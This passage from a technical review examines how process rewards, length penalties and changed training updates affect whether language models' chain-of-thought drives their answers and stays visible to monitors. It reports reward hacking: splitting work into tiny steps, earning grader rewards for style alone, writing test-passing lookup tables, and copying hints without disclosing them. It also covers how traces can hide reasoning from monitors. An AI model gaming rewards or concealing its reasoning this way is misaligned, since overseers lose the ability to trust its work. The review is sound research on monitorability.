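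| Answer plus credit based on the share of steps before the first error | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| First-error credit | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

Step scores usually lowered accuracy when the researchers reduced them to one number per output. Only the method that assigned different credit to different steps improved accuracy in all three models. But when the researchers rewarded every step before the first mistake, the model split its work into many tiny steps because this increased its reward. They reduced the splitting by withholding credit from the last part of the correct section.

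In *ScalePRM* (2025), reinforcement learning (RL) with a process reward model (PRM) reached 41.1% average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38% for RL that rewarded answers matching known solutions. The PRM wrote out its reasoning before judging each step. RL with a PRM that judged steps immediately reached only 34%, so the result depended heavily on the quality of the grader.

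A weak grader can also reward text that only looks like good reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports models that earned rewards above 0.9 from process reward models (PRMs) while their accuracy stayed near zero, and attributes 43% of the reward gains to style. *VeriGate* (2026) considers PRMs risky as the main reward for this reason. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends limiting PRM scores or combining them with checks on the answer.

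Two other papers report improvements in what they call faithfulness. *GRACE* (2026) tests whether the supplied context supports each reasoning step. After training on the task reward alone, Qwen3-1.7B did better on the task, but its faithfulness score fell from 67.7 to 63.6 according to one judge model and from 68.2 to 64.8 according to another. Adding a PRM improved both. *FaithRL* (2026) rewards steps that the required evidence supports and discourages unsupported steps even when the answer is right. It increased the proportion of supported steps by 31.1% on tasks like those in training and by 6.5% on others.

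Here, faithfulness means only that a step agrees with the evidence. A model could quote the right passage, draw a sound conclusion from it and still produce its answer without using that reasoning. None of these experiments replaced or edited the traces after training to check whether the answers changed.

### Valid steps and used steps

Pan and colleagues call the underlying problem faithfulness bias, meaning that a reward model favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. They separate faithfulness from correctness. A language model can write a correct derivation that it never used, or accurately describe reasoning that was wrong. A reward model receives only the generated text, so it can't reliably distinguish reasoning that produced an answer from reasoning that the language model made up to justify it.

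They consider this harder to fix than a bias towards long responses. Developers can reduce a length bias by refining the reward, but improving a score based on text may improve only the appearance of the reasoning. Much of their evidence comes from hint tests and from reward models that judge whole responses, such as those in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, so it doesn't directly show what step graders do. The argument about what a grader can observe applies to step graders too, though.

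Answer-only grading rewards two models equally if they give the same answers. A step grader also rewards them equally if their traces match, even if only one of them uses its trace to reach its answers.

Step grading still rules out more bypasses than answer-only grading, because it can lower the reward for a missing, unrelated or false trace. The remaining bypasses are those where the model writes valid reasoning but doesn't use it to reach its answer.

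If the total reward adds step scores to a reward for the right answer, it can encourage a model to ignore its own mistakes. After writing "84 divided by 7 is 13", the model has lost the reward for that step, but it can still earn the answer reward by copying a correct guess of 36 from the prompt. If it continued from its mistake instead, it would reach 39 and earn neither reward.

Even a grader looking for the steps that mattered would have trouble identifying them from the text. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in solutions to mathematics problems changed the chance that a model would reach its original answer, by sampling 50 continuations from every point between steps. In one geometry solution, a remark that the problem setup might contain an error left that chance unchanged. A similar remark about the coordinates of one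 point exposed a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

Such steps were fairly rare. Language models asked to find them did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. A model trained to find them did well on solutions with wrong answers but poorly on solutions with right ones. This is a problem for step graders, because a bypass is hardest to spot when both the answer and the working are right.

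The same measurements are ambiguous as evidence of bypass. Qwen3-1.7B was likely to succeed from the first step onwards in 61% of responses with its thinking mode on, compared with 24% with it off. Du and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had effectively solved more problems before it began to write. However, each continuation included further reasoning, so a high starting chance of success may only mean that the model could reliably work out the answer in text.

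### How valid steps could encourage their use

A good reply to the argument about faithfulness bias is that a reward for valid steps can make answering through the stated reasoning more useful, even if the reward doesn't directly favour doing so. The answer reward can then strengthen that way of answering.

The earlier toy model, in which a model chooses between two possible answers using a hint and a trace, shows how. The hint is right 75% of the time and the trace 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the trace is right in 75% of the cases where the two disagree. Now suppose process supervision raises the trace's accuracy to 98%:

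Trace right, hint wrong = 0.98 × 0.25 = 0.245

Hint right, trace wrong = 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.015

The trace is now right in about 94% of disagreements, so a reward on the answer more strongly favors following the trace. Step rewards could also help early in training, when a model that still calculates badly might otherwise learn to copy the hint. First-error credit reinforces the model's correct calculations even when it doesn't finish the problem.

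Yu and colleagues provide some indirect support. Giving a model a few good worked traces before RL made its answers depend more on its reasoning after RL. They also found that traces with higher causal importance and sufficiency tended to contain more concrete steps and calculations. But the worked traces were examples to imitate, not rewards for individual steps, and the link with concrete steps is only a correlation. Tasks that require written calculation could produce both the concrete steps and the dependence on them.

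The reply is also weaker when the model can already answer reliably without its stated reasoning. If a hint is always right, or the model can do the whole calculation within its layers, better written steps won't be a more reliable guide to the answer. The model could then write valid steps to satisfy the step grader and still answer directly. Process supervision therefore seems most likely to encourage models to answer through their stated reasoning on problems where that reasoning can be more reliable than the alternatives.

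### An experiment to decide between them

A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same prompts with the same reward for correct answers, adding a step grader to only one. Researchers would then compare versions of the two copies that have similar accuracy, using problems the model can solve with or without a trace. Problems that require written steps would reveal little, because both copies would have to use their traces.

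The researchers would then change an intermediate number in each trace and update every later step to match. This is a better test than leaving an obvious mistake in place, because process supervision may teach a model to correct mistakes, which can look like ignoring the trace. They should also change the hint while keeping the trace fixed, to measure the hint's direct effect on the answer.

If the step-graded model's answers follow the edited traces more often than the other model's do, and the changed hints less often, that would support the reply. If its steps are valid more often but its answers follow the edited traces no more often, that would support Pan and colleagues' concern. The result could differ between tasks, so the test should include problems with and without an easy shortcut.

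Intervening on single steps could add detail. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) defines a step's importance by whether the computation behind it mediates the model's prediction of the answer, and estimates this from changes in the model's confidence. This measure bears more directly than a validity label on whether the model answers through its stated reasoning. But the computation behind a step may matter even if its wording doesn't, so a high score could also reflect internalised reasoning. Testing whether the model uses the written text still requires editing the steps. *CRoS* (2026) adds a measure of the trace's influence on the answer to the reward, which process supervision normally leaves out.

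## Length penalties

Developers use length penalties because long traces are slow and expensive to produce. A length penalty needs only a token count, unlike process supervision, which requires a grader that can read the trace. The penalty is the same for a decisive step as for a digression of equal length, so which one the model drops depends on what it can leave out while still getting the answer right.

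### A discount for short answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, rewarded correct answers by an amount that shrinks with length:

Reward = correct × (1 − α × σ(z))

z = (length − average length of correct outputs) ÷ standard deviation of their lengths

Here "correct" is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are calculated from the model's correct outputs for the same question, and the length includes the trace and the final response.

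Suppose the correct outputs for a question average 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 500, and α is 0.4. Two correct outputs would earn:

1,500 tokens: z = −1, σ(z) = 0.27, reward = 1 − 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.89

2,500 tokens: z = +1, σ(z) = 0.73, reward = 1 − 0.4 × 0.73 = 0.71

A wrong answer gets no reward at any length, and a correct one always gets more than 0.6, so a short wrong answer never scores higher than a long correct one. But a model can still raise its expected reward by risking a short answer. A correct 20-token answer with no working would get 0.99. Answering this way would therefore have a higher expected reward than 1,500 tokens of reliable working if the answer were right at least 90% of the time, and higher than 2,500 tokens if it were right about 71% of the time.

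The average also changes during training. Once correct outputs average 1,000 tokens, a 1,500-token output counts as long, so the pressure to shorten outputs doesn't stop at any particular length.

Arora and Zanette proved that if a model could give any probability to any output, the version that maximised their reward would always be correct, and its outputs would on average be no longer than the shortest correct one. They offer this as a reason to think that shortening traces need not reduce accuracy. However, the shortest correct output for a mathematics question is the answer alone, so the ideal model in their proof would write no trace. A real model keeps its trace only where it can't answer as reliably without one.

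The original GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can make a small length penalty act like a large one. If every output in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in the penalty and lie between 1 − α and 1. If they are spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation is α ÷ √12, and dividing by it gives the shortest output an advantage of √3 and the longest −√3, whatever the value of α. When Arora and Zanette used this division, outputs shrank quickly and accuracy fell sharply, so they left it out.

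### Other ways to reward brevity

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, by researchers at the University of Sheffield and AstraZeneca, compares three other designs: a fixed budget, a target length stated in the prompt, and a reward relative to the other outputs in the group. A fourth design, the cosine length reward, varies with output length along half a cosine wave, from one value for very short outputs to another at a maximum length.

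The table applies each design to the same two correct outputs. The settings are illustrative, and output lengths in the group range from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens.

| Design | Reward for a correct output | 1,500 tokens | 2,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.4 | 1 − α × σ(z) | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Fixed budget of 2,000 tokens | 1 if the answer arrives within the budget, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
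| Target of 2,000 tokens | 1 − 0.0003 × distance from the target | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Relative to the group | 1 + 0.4 × (0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)) | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Cosine, falling from 1 to 0.5 over 4,000 tokens | 0.5 + 0.25 × (1 + cos(π × length ÷ 4,000)) | 0.85 | 0.65 |

A fixed budget gives a model no incentive to shorten outputs that already fit. A target length penalises outputs that are too short or too long, and a user can raise the target later. The group-relative reward resembles Arora and Zanette's, because it always gives the shorter of two correct outputs a higher reward. For wrong answers, cosine rewards often penalise long outputs less than short ones, so that a model keeps working on problems it hasn't solved.

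### Two predictions

Length penalties may encourage models to answer without using their stated reasoning. In the earlier example, a penalty made copying a hint earn a higher reward than calculating the answer, even though copying was less accurate. The same could happen whenever a model can answer nearly as well without that reasoning.

The opposing prediction is that a length penalty will increase the share of the reasoning that affects the answer. Removing text that doesn't affect the answer saves tokens without lowering accuracy, so training should remove that text first, including any vestigial reasoning.

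A length penalty can raise the share of a trace that the answer depends on without making the answer depend more on the trace. Suppose a trace has 100 sentences and the answer depends on ten of them. If training cuts the trace to 20 sentences and keeps those ten, the share rises from 10% to 50%, but the answer still depends on the same ten sentences.

Both predictions could also be true of one model at different times, if training removes padding first and useful steps later. The predictions are the same for easy questions, where a model may not need a trace. Arora and Zanette asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B what 1 + 1 is. Before training, it wrote more than a page about apples, number lines and the axioms of arithmetic. After training with α at 0.4, its trace was three sentences long.

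Their wider results fit this pattern. With α at 0.2, the model's outputs became 83% shorter on GSM8K's school problems but only 27% shorter on the much harder AIME. They also trained a base model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a puzzle where it had to make a target number from a few given numbers. In one trace without a penalty, the model wrote "but this doesn't work" after each failed attempt. In another trace, with a penalty, it kept the sums but cut the commentary to "Nope". This is the kind of compression described in the second prediction, though the penalised model's best accuracy was also lower, at about 60% compared with 67%.

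Stronger penalties reduced signs of backtracking and checking as well as padding. On MATH500, raising α to 0.4 cut the 7B model's average output from 4,086 to 1,678 tokens. Phrases that signal backtracking, such as "wait", fell from 19.1 to 6.4 per problem, and phrases that signal checking fell from 4.6 to 1.2. Both fell by a larger proportion than output length, and accuracy dropped from 93.2% to 84.4%.

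A length penalty can also move the working from the trace to the final response. In one example at the strongest penalty, the trace only lists the steps to take, and the arithmetic appears in the final response. Reasoning models often write a solution twice, once in the trace and once for the user, so deleting either copy saves tokens. If the model drops the copy in the trace, the answer may still follow from written working, but a monitor that reads only the trace won't see it.

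### Fewer mentions, more admissions

Arora and Zanette tested the model on 5,000 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. They counted a hint as mentioned if the trace contained a word such as "Stanford" or "professor". The accuracy figures below come from GSM8K, as do the token counts, which show how much each penalty shortened the model's responses.

| 7B model | Tokens on GSM8K | Accuracy on GSM8K | Traces that mention the hint |
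|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,547 | 92.0% | 62.2% |
| α = 0.05 | 746 | 90.7% | 58.3% |
| α = 0.1 | 528 | 90.3% | 48.0% |
| α = 0.2 | 263 | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| α = 0.4 | 133 | 83.6% | 51.5% |

An ordinary instruction-tuned model mentioned the hint in 30.1% of cases. Arora and Zanette conclude that compression generally makes models less faithful, but that compressed models remain much more faithful than models without reasoning training.

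The decline isn't steady. The rate is lowest at α = 0.1 and didn't fall further when the outputs were compressed by another three quarters. The test also left out the existing model trained on the same problems with no penalty. Jia and colleagues saw disclosure fall during ordinary RL on mathematics, so part of this decline may have nothing to do with length.

In a two-week project in early 2026, two researchers found the opposite. They trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B with nearly the same reward and the same set of math problems, and cut Qwen3-4B's outputs to as little as 15% of their original length. In tests with several kinds of hint, disclosure rose with the strength of the penalty and the number of training steps. Across models and checkpoints, the rise was roughly proportional to the compression.

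Arora and Zanette counted any trace that mentioned the hint as disclosure. In the later project, a trace counted only if a language model judged that it presented the hint as a reason for the answer. A trace that says "the professor thinks it's C, but I should work it out myself" and then settles on C counts as disclosure under the first rule but not the second.

A length penalty can make a model mention hints less often but cite them as reasons more often. Suppose that, of 100 answers changed by a professor's hint, 62 traces mention the hint before training and 20 of those cite it as a reason. After training, 52 mention it and 30 of those cite it as a reason. The penalty could plausibly have this effect by removing long deliberation about whether to trust the professor and leaving only statements such as "the professor suggests C, so C".

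The 2026 researchers checked this explanation on Arora and Zanette's trained models. When they counted any mention of the hint as disclosure, they reproduced the published rates within the margin of error for all but one model. When they counted only traces that relied on the hint, disclosure rose with the length penalty for every kind of hint.

They also had to try the hint in different places to match the published figures, because disclosure rates differed considerably between the start, middle and end of the prompt. In their main tests, they put the hint in the middle, where it changed the most answers. Rates from studies that place the hint differently are therefore hard to compare, even if the studies use the same scoring rule.

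### Are short traces simply more open?

A simple explanation for the rise is that short traces were already more open, and the penalty made the model write more of them. In the hint tests that Chen and colleagues ran at Anthropic, traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that disclosed it. But models also tended to disclose the hint less often on harder questions, which usually need longer traces, so difficulty could explain both the omissions and the length.

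The 2026 researchers tested this explanation by sorting Qwen3-4B's traces by length. They calculated the disclosure rate that the trained model would have if it had its new mix of lengths but disclosed hints as often at each length as the starting model did:

Predicted rate = sum over lengths of (share of the trained model's traces at that length × starting model's disclosure rate at that length)

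For example, suppose the starting model discloses hints in 50% of short traces and 30% of long ones, and 20% of its traces are short. Its overall rate is 34%. If 70% of traces are short after training, the predicted rate is 44%. If the trained model actually discloses 58% of hints, the shift in length accounts for at most 10 points of the 24-point rise.

At the strongest penalty, about 59% of the rise in disclosure remained after accounting for trace length, because the penalised models disclosed more than the starting model even in traces of the same length. The calculation doesn't prove that shorter traces caused the other 41%, because the questions that produced short traces may also have changed.

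The researchers didn't find out what caused the rest. The reward didn't directly encourage disclosure, since it applied only to correct solutions of problems without hints. The penalised model was also more likely to say it had used a hint when asked afterwards, even when shown a trace written by the starting model. That suggests a broader change in how the model reports what influenced its answers.

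NeuronFeed describes another experiment, on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, in which compressed traces mentioned misleading hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often, while the hints changed answers at nearly the same rate. This is a second-hand summary and deserves little weight, but its result on mentions is consistent with Arora and Zanette's.

### Three rewards compared

The largest comparison so far is *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, which trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think with each of three methods: a fixed budget, a target length and a group-relative reward. The researchers tested each target-length model with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, for 15 settings in all.

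One study tested monitorability with two kinds of influence. In the sycophancy test, the prompt revealed a user's views directly or through material such as emails, and a monitor judged whether the model had adjusted its advice to match. No trained model's monitorability score (g-mean²) fell by more than 0.08, although some reasoning traces were 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces began by summarising the user's profile.

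The other test used 150 medical questions with an added sentence such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. But with the 512-token target, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

Scores tended to drop more when training had shortened the traces more relative to the starting model's (correlation 0.68). A short trace alone wasn't enough to cause a low score. Olmo3-7B trained with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with a fixed budget, but scored 0.49 compared with 0.83.

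The disclosures failed in two ways. The monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the added sentence in 40% of the relevant answers at the 512-token target, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B often mentioned the sentence but presented it as confirmation of its own view, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". Such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A keyword search would count them as disclosure, but a judge looking for an admission that the sentence was a reason for the answer wouldn't.

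This is the opposite of the 2026 project's result, where admissions rose, so the choice of scoring rule can't explain all of the conflict. The rewards, hints and degrees of compression also differed. A model that must finish in 512 tokens may drop an admission that a model with a relative penalty would keep.

The same researchers measured faithfulness by whether a trace helps someone predict the model's other answers. Three language models saw the trained model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a similar one, first without the trace and then with it:

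Predictive gain = (accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

The gain from a trace is the increase in accuracy divided by the largest increase possible. If the trace raises accuracy from 60% to 72%, the gain is 0.12 ÷ 0.40, or 30%. The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. With the group-relative reward, Qwen3-4B's traces became 75% shorter and the gain fell from 32.7% to 23.0%. But the same reward made Qwen3-8B's traces 65% shorter and raised the gain from 29.8% to 33.1%.

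Most of the losses came from models answering less consistently, which makes their answers harder to predict from any trace. Changes in the gain correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and almost nobody else. After training with a 1,000-token target, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for those patients, about half of samples for patients in the prediabetic range, and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its traces still named glucose as the main factor.

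This could mean either that the answers no longer reliably follow the stated reason, which would be bypass, or that the traces reach different conclusions from one sample to the next and the answers follow them faithfully. The measure can't distinguish the two because the researchers didn't swap or edit the traces.

They also summarise two earlier studies. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that penalising word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although some models evaded the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and found that they did in toy tasks.

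### Caps on length

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* varied the maximum output length during training. Traces revealed more to the monitor under shorter limits. Average monitorability was 0.36 with a cap of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192.

Unlike a penalty, a cap gives no extra reward for finishing early. Under a cap of 4,096 tokens, correct outputs of 300 and 3,000 tokens earn the same reward. A cap below a model's usual output length does create pressure to shorten, and then works like the fixed budget described above. This probably happened for some outputs in the Harvard study. Arora and Zanette measured an average of 5,278 tokens on MATH500 for one of its two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

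The result is still only weak evidence about length penalties. A higher cap also lets a model learn from long solutions that a lower cap would cut off, so the runs differ both in length and in which problems produced a reward.

### When useful steps go

The 2026 project also looked for tasks where brevity reduced accuracy. In one, Qwen3-4B counted the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained only one, "independant". The starting model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with α at 0.4, accuracy fell to 84%. In half of the wrong answers, the model checked the text paragraph by paragraph instead and reported no mistakes. With 100 attempts per model, the drop is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

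When the model checks a whole paragraph at once, it has to detect the mistake within its layers, whereas checking word by word would have written the mistake out in the trace. In these cases the internal computation failed to detect the mistake, so the trace missed it, and the answer followed from the trace. The model could still do the task carefully, since it returned to the word-by-word method when the researchers told it to think step by step.

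In one coding task, the model had to move one function out of a class and return the whole program. After longer training with a stronger length penalty, it often left out the unchanged code that followed. A judge monitoring the reasoning traces couldn't tell when this would happen, because the model didn't mention leaving code out. When the researchers rearranged the program so that the later code needed editing, the model included it again.

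With the right training, models can also learn to work out answers without writing their steps. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng and colleagues (2024) began with models trained to write out their steps. They then removed the steps a few at a time, training the models to reach the answer from what was left, until the models wrote only the answer. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, learned to multiply nine-digit numbers this way with up to 99% accuracy. The same model, trained to answer directly from the start, couldn't multiply numbers of more than four digits. Mistral 7B scored over 50% on GSM8K without writing any steps.

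This is the best evidence that a model can learn to do internally the computation it used to write down. The written steps seem to have helped the network find a direct method that it couldn't learn from answers alone. A length penalty also shortens the written steps gradually, so it might similarly turn a model that needs them into one that doesn't.

The comparison is limited because Deng and colleagues directly removed the reasoning steps and trained on known answers, whereas RL can only reinforce short outputs that already happen to be correct. They also trained specialised models on narrow tasks. Multiplication is in TC⁰, the class of problems that a network of fixed depth can handle in principle, so the result doesn't show that a model could work without written steps on problems that need many steps in sequence.

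### Routing and disclosure

Most of this evidence concerns what traces reveal, and only Deng and colleagues' result directly concerns the route to the answer.

| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Mentions of the hint in Arora and Zanette's models | Disclosure |
| Admissions of relying on the hint in the 2026 project | Disclosure |
| g-mean² with shorter traces or different caps | Disclosure, as judged by a monitor |
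| Predictive gain | How well a trace forecasts other answers |
| Accuracy on the spelling task | Whether the model needed the steps it dropped |
| Multiplication after the steps are removed | Routing, because no trace remains |

Zaman and Srivastava showed that a model can mention a hint less often without bypassing its stated reasoning more often. Even a model that writes "the professor suggests C, so C" may have copied C straight from the prompt.

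Trace length can also bias the standard routing measures. Gradient measures favour longer traces, while cutting traces at fixed fractions favours shorter ones, because removing half of a dense trace takes out more useful steps than removing half of a padded one. Swapping whole traces avoids both problems. Researchers could train one copy of a model with a length penalty and one without, give each copy traces of the same length that lead to different answers, and count how often it gives the answer the trace leads to.

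## Training that pushes the answer back through the reasoning

None of the five reward designs directly rewards a model for using its trace to reach the answer. Researchers have tried to add this incentive by changing the training update, limiting what the model can see when it answers, or adding a term to the reward. Some of these methods change how the model reaches its answer. Others mainly change what the trace reveals, which can help a monitor even if the model still gets its answer straight from the prompt.

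### Same reward, different update

Jia and colleagues kept the same reward but changed how the update uses it. Their four methods sample outputs, grade them and calculate advantages as ordinary GRPO does, but differ from it in the next step, when the network recomputes the probability of each token and adjusts its weights.

The update mask stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt during this recomputation. If z(i, j) is the attention score from token i to token j, the mask sets:

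z(i, j) = −∞ for every answer token i and prompt token j

A score of minus infinity becomes an attention weight of zero, so the update can no longer make the answer more likely by strengthening the answer tokens' attention to the prompt. The drawback is that the model could attend to the prompt when it sampled the answer but can't when the update scores that answer.

The gradient mask avoids the mismatch. Answer tokens attend to the prompt as usual, but the update treats that attention as fixed and so can't directly reinforce it.

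The CoT gradient restricts which positions can change the network's weights. For a layer with input X, weights W and bias b, let m be 1 at the positions of the trace and 0 everywhere else:

Output = (X × m) W + (X × (1 − m)) W_fixed + b

W_fixed has the same values as W, but the update treats it as a constant. The layer's output is therefore unchanged, and only the trace positions contribute to W's update. The answer's error still reaches those positions through attention, so the update can improve the computation the answer uses.

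The fourth method, Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training (FACT), makes the prompt a less reliable source. It shifts the network's internal representation of the prompt by a small amount, ε, in the direction that does most harm, and then computes the update with the shifted version:

Shift = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the prompt's representation)

The wording of the trace stays the same, so an answer that relies on it should degrade less than one that relies on details of the prompt.

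| Method | What it blocks or disturbs | Works with flash attention | Extra computation grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer's attention to the prompt | No | The square of the text's length |
| Gradient mask | Learning through that attention | No | The square of the text's length |
| CoT gradient | Direct learning at prompt and answer positions | Yes | The text's length |
| FACT | The network's representation of the prompt | Yes | The text's length |

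Flash attention is a standard way to compute attention without storing a score for every pair of tokens. The two masks need those scores, so a text five times as long takes about 25 times as much extra computation and memory.

### Shortcuts that become visible

Standard training on hinted arithmetic had taught Gemma3-1B to copy the professor's guess without mentioning it. All four methods made the guess appear in substantially more traces, but most of the models still levelled off near 75% accuracy, the score for always copying the guess. The CoT gradient did better than the other methods when the guess was wrong, so it seems to have partly prevented the copying as well as making it more visible.

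Training with either mask or the CoT gradient also changed how the model reached its answer. When Jia and colleagues edited the guessed number, these models' answers depended on the trace about as much as on the prompt, or more, whereas the standard model had come to follow the prompt. FACT improved on standard training less consistently. A model can pass this test by writing the professor's number in its trace and copying it from there, so answering through the trace doesn't guarantee that the model did any arithmetic.

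On code repair, Gemma3-4B still wrote lookup tables that passed the visible tests under every method, and no method did much better than standard training on the hidden tests. With the CoT gradient, the update mask and FACT, the model often wrote the lookup table in its trace first. A language model judge rated nearly all the hacking outputs under the CoT gradient as disclosing the hack in the trace. The pattern was similar in Gemma3-12B.

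The gradient mask failed on code, where the model's traces almost never disclosed the lookup tables, just as under standard training. This is probably because the model could already copy test cases from the prompt before training. The gradient mask stops the update from changing the attention the model uses to copy them but leaves that attention working, so a lookup table earns the reward whatever the trace contains. The update mask instead trains the model to produce the table from the trace. Outputs whose traces contain the test cases should then pass more often, and the trace term of the update reinforces those traces.

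The third experiment used DAPO-Math, with hints added only in testing. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with both masks took too much compute for responses of up to 10,000 tokens, so the researchers compared standard training with the CoT gradient alone. The two models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. But the standard model disclosed the hints less and less, while the CoT-gradient model's explicit disclosure stayed stable and its implicit disclosure reached around 90%. By the gradient measures, its answers also depended more on the trace and less on the prompt, including when it followed the hint.

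Within each experiment, the models had the same prompts and the same reward but differed in whether they answered through their stated reasoning or around it. This confirms that rewarding the answer does not determine which route a model takes. A developer who can't write a better reward may therefore still be able to change the route. The evidence covers models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, none of which had been through long reasoning training beforehand.

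Internalised reasoning could survive all four methods, because none of them removes what the network computes about the prompt at the trace positions.

### Teaching a model to follow different traces

FRODO, an older method from Paul and colleagues, uses two small models and trains the second to change its answer when the trace changes. The first model writes the trace and is trained with DPO to prefer correct reasoning over reasoning that is irrelevant or leads to a different answer. The second reads the question and the trace and gives the answer.

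The second model's training combines three losses. Here x is the question, r₁ is a correct trace with the correct answer y₁, and r₂ is a counterfactual trace that leads to a different answer, y₂:

Answer loss = −log p(y₁ | x, r₁)

Counterfactual loss = −log p(y₂ | x, r₂)

Margin loss = max(0, 1 − (h(x, r₁, y₁) − h(x, r₂, y₁)))

The counterfactual loss teaches the model to give a wrong answer when the trace argues for one. A model that ignores the trace can't do well on both of the first two losses, because the question is the same in each. In the margin loss, h is the model's raw score for the correct answer. If that score is 4.0 after the correct trace and 3.5 after the counterfactual one, the loss is 0.5, and it reaches zero once the gap is at least 1. (The published formula has a plus sign where this one has a minus. That would shrink the gap instead of widening it, so it is probably a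 typing error.)

Paul and colleagues tested how much T5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, changed its answers when given counterfactual traces from GPT-4. The figures are indirect effects in percentage points. QuaRel is a set of questions about how one quantity affects another.

| Training | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning without traces | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with traces | 32.2 | 29.2 |
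| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |
| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| FRODO without the margin loss | 36.2 | 30.6 |

Training made the models' answers depend more on their stated reasoning, though the change was modest on QuaRel. The counterfactual loss contributed most, even though the margin loss directly targets the indirect effect. Accuracy also rose. On StrategyQA, T5-3B reached 82.1%, compared with 65.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on traces, and Mistral-7B reached 81.9%, compared with 78.2%. The models tested ranged from 770 million to 7 billion parameters.

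Following the trace is a drawback when the trace is wrong. The counterfactual loss discourages the model from correcting a bad step, the kind of correction GPT-4 made on mathematics. FRODO is meant to compensate by improving the model that writes the traces. A model can also follow a trace trivially, by copying the answer from it. Paul and colleagues noticed that the traces for multiple-choice questions often contained the answer, and that a model with ordinary fine-tuning learned to do this.

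### Taking the question away

A stricter approach hides the question when the model answers. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write a short trace from the question and then predict the answer from that trace alone. "Markovian" refers to Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the current one.

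The reward compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of the original:

Reward = log p(correct answer | trace) − log p_frozen(correct answer | frozen model's trace)

If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 after its own trace, and the frozen model gives it 0.2 after its own trace, the reward is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The update reinforces traces that earn high rewards. It also directly trains the model to predict the right answer from a given trace, because the same network writes the trace and predicts the answer. A penalty for drifting from the original model's traces discourages the model from inventing a private code.

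Viteri and colleagues trained a second version the same way, except that it could see the question when answering. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, SVAMP contains short arithmetic word problems, and MMLU contains questions on many academic subjects. The arithmetic task is to add 15 numbers.

| Task | Before training | Question visible | Question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
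| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Arithmetic | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |

Hiding the question reduced accuracy only slightly, except on MMLU and, to a lesser extent, GSM8K. Accuracy may have dropped most on MMLU because its traces, limited to 150 tokens, had to include whatever the model needed from the question and its options.

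The researchers then corrupted the traces by deleting or replacing parts of them. On ARC-Challenge, the model that couldn't see the question lost 25 percentage points more accuracy than the one that could. The difference was 11.2 points on SVAMP and about 5 on GSM8K. On arithmetic it was slightly negative, because both models relied on their written sums. Replacing 20% of the characters there made about half of each model's correct answers wrong.

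Much of this difference follows from the design, since a model that can't see the question has only the trace to answer from. A harder test would be to restore the question after training and check whether the answer still follows an edited trace.

Even so, this method blocks the direct route from question to answer more completely than the others. When the model answers, it rereads the trace without the question or the activations from when it wrote the trace, so only the words can carry information. Those words also seem to be ordinary language. As Llama 3.1 8B trained, its traces became more useful to three other models for predicting GSM8K answers, including GPT-2, which is probably too weak to decode a hidden message.

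The design can't control how the model arrives at the trace. The model sees the question and any hint while writing, so it could settle on the professor's 39 at once and then write working that leads there. Viteri and colleagues accept this possibility and claim only that the trace is sufficient for the answer. Their tests used models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Rewarding informative traces

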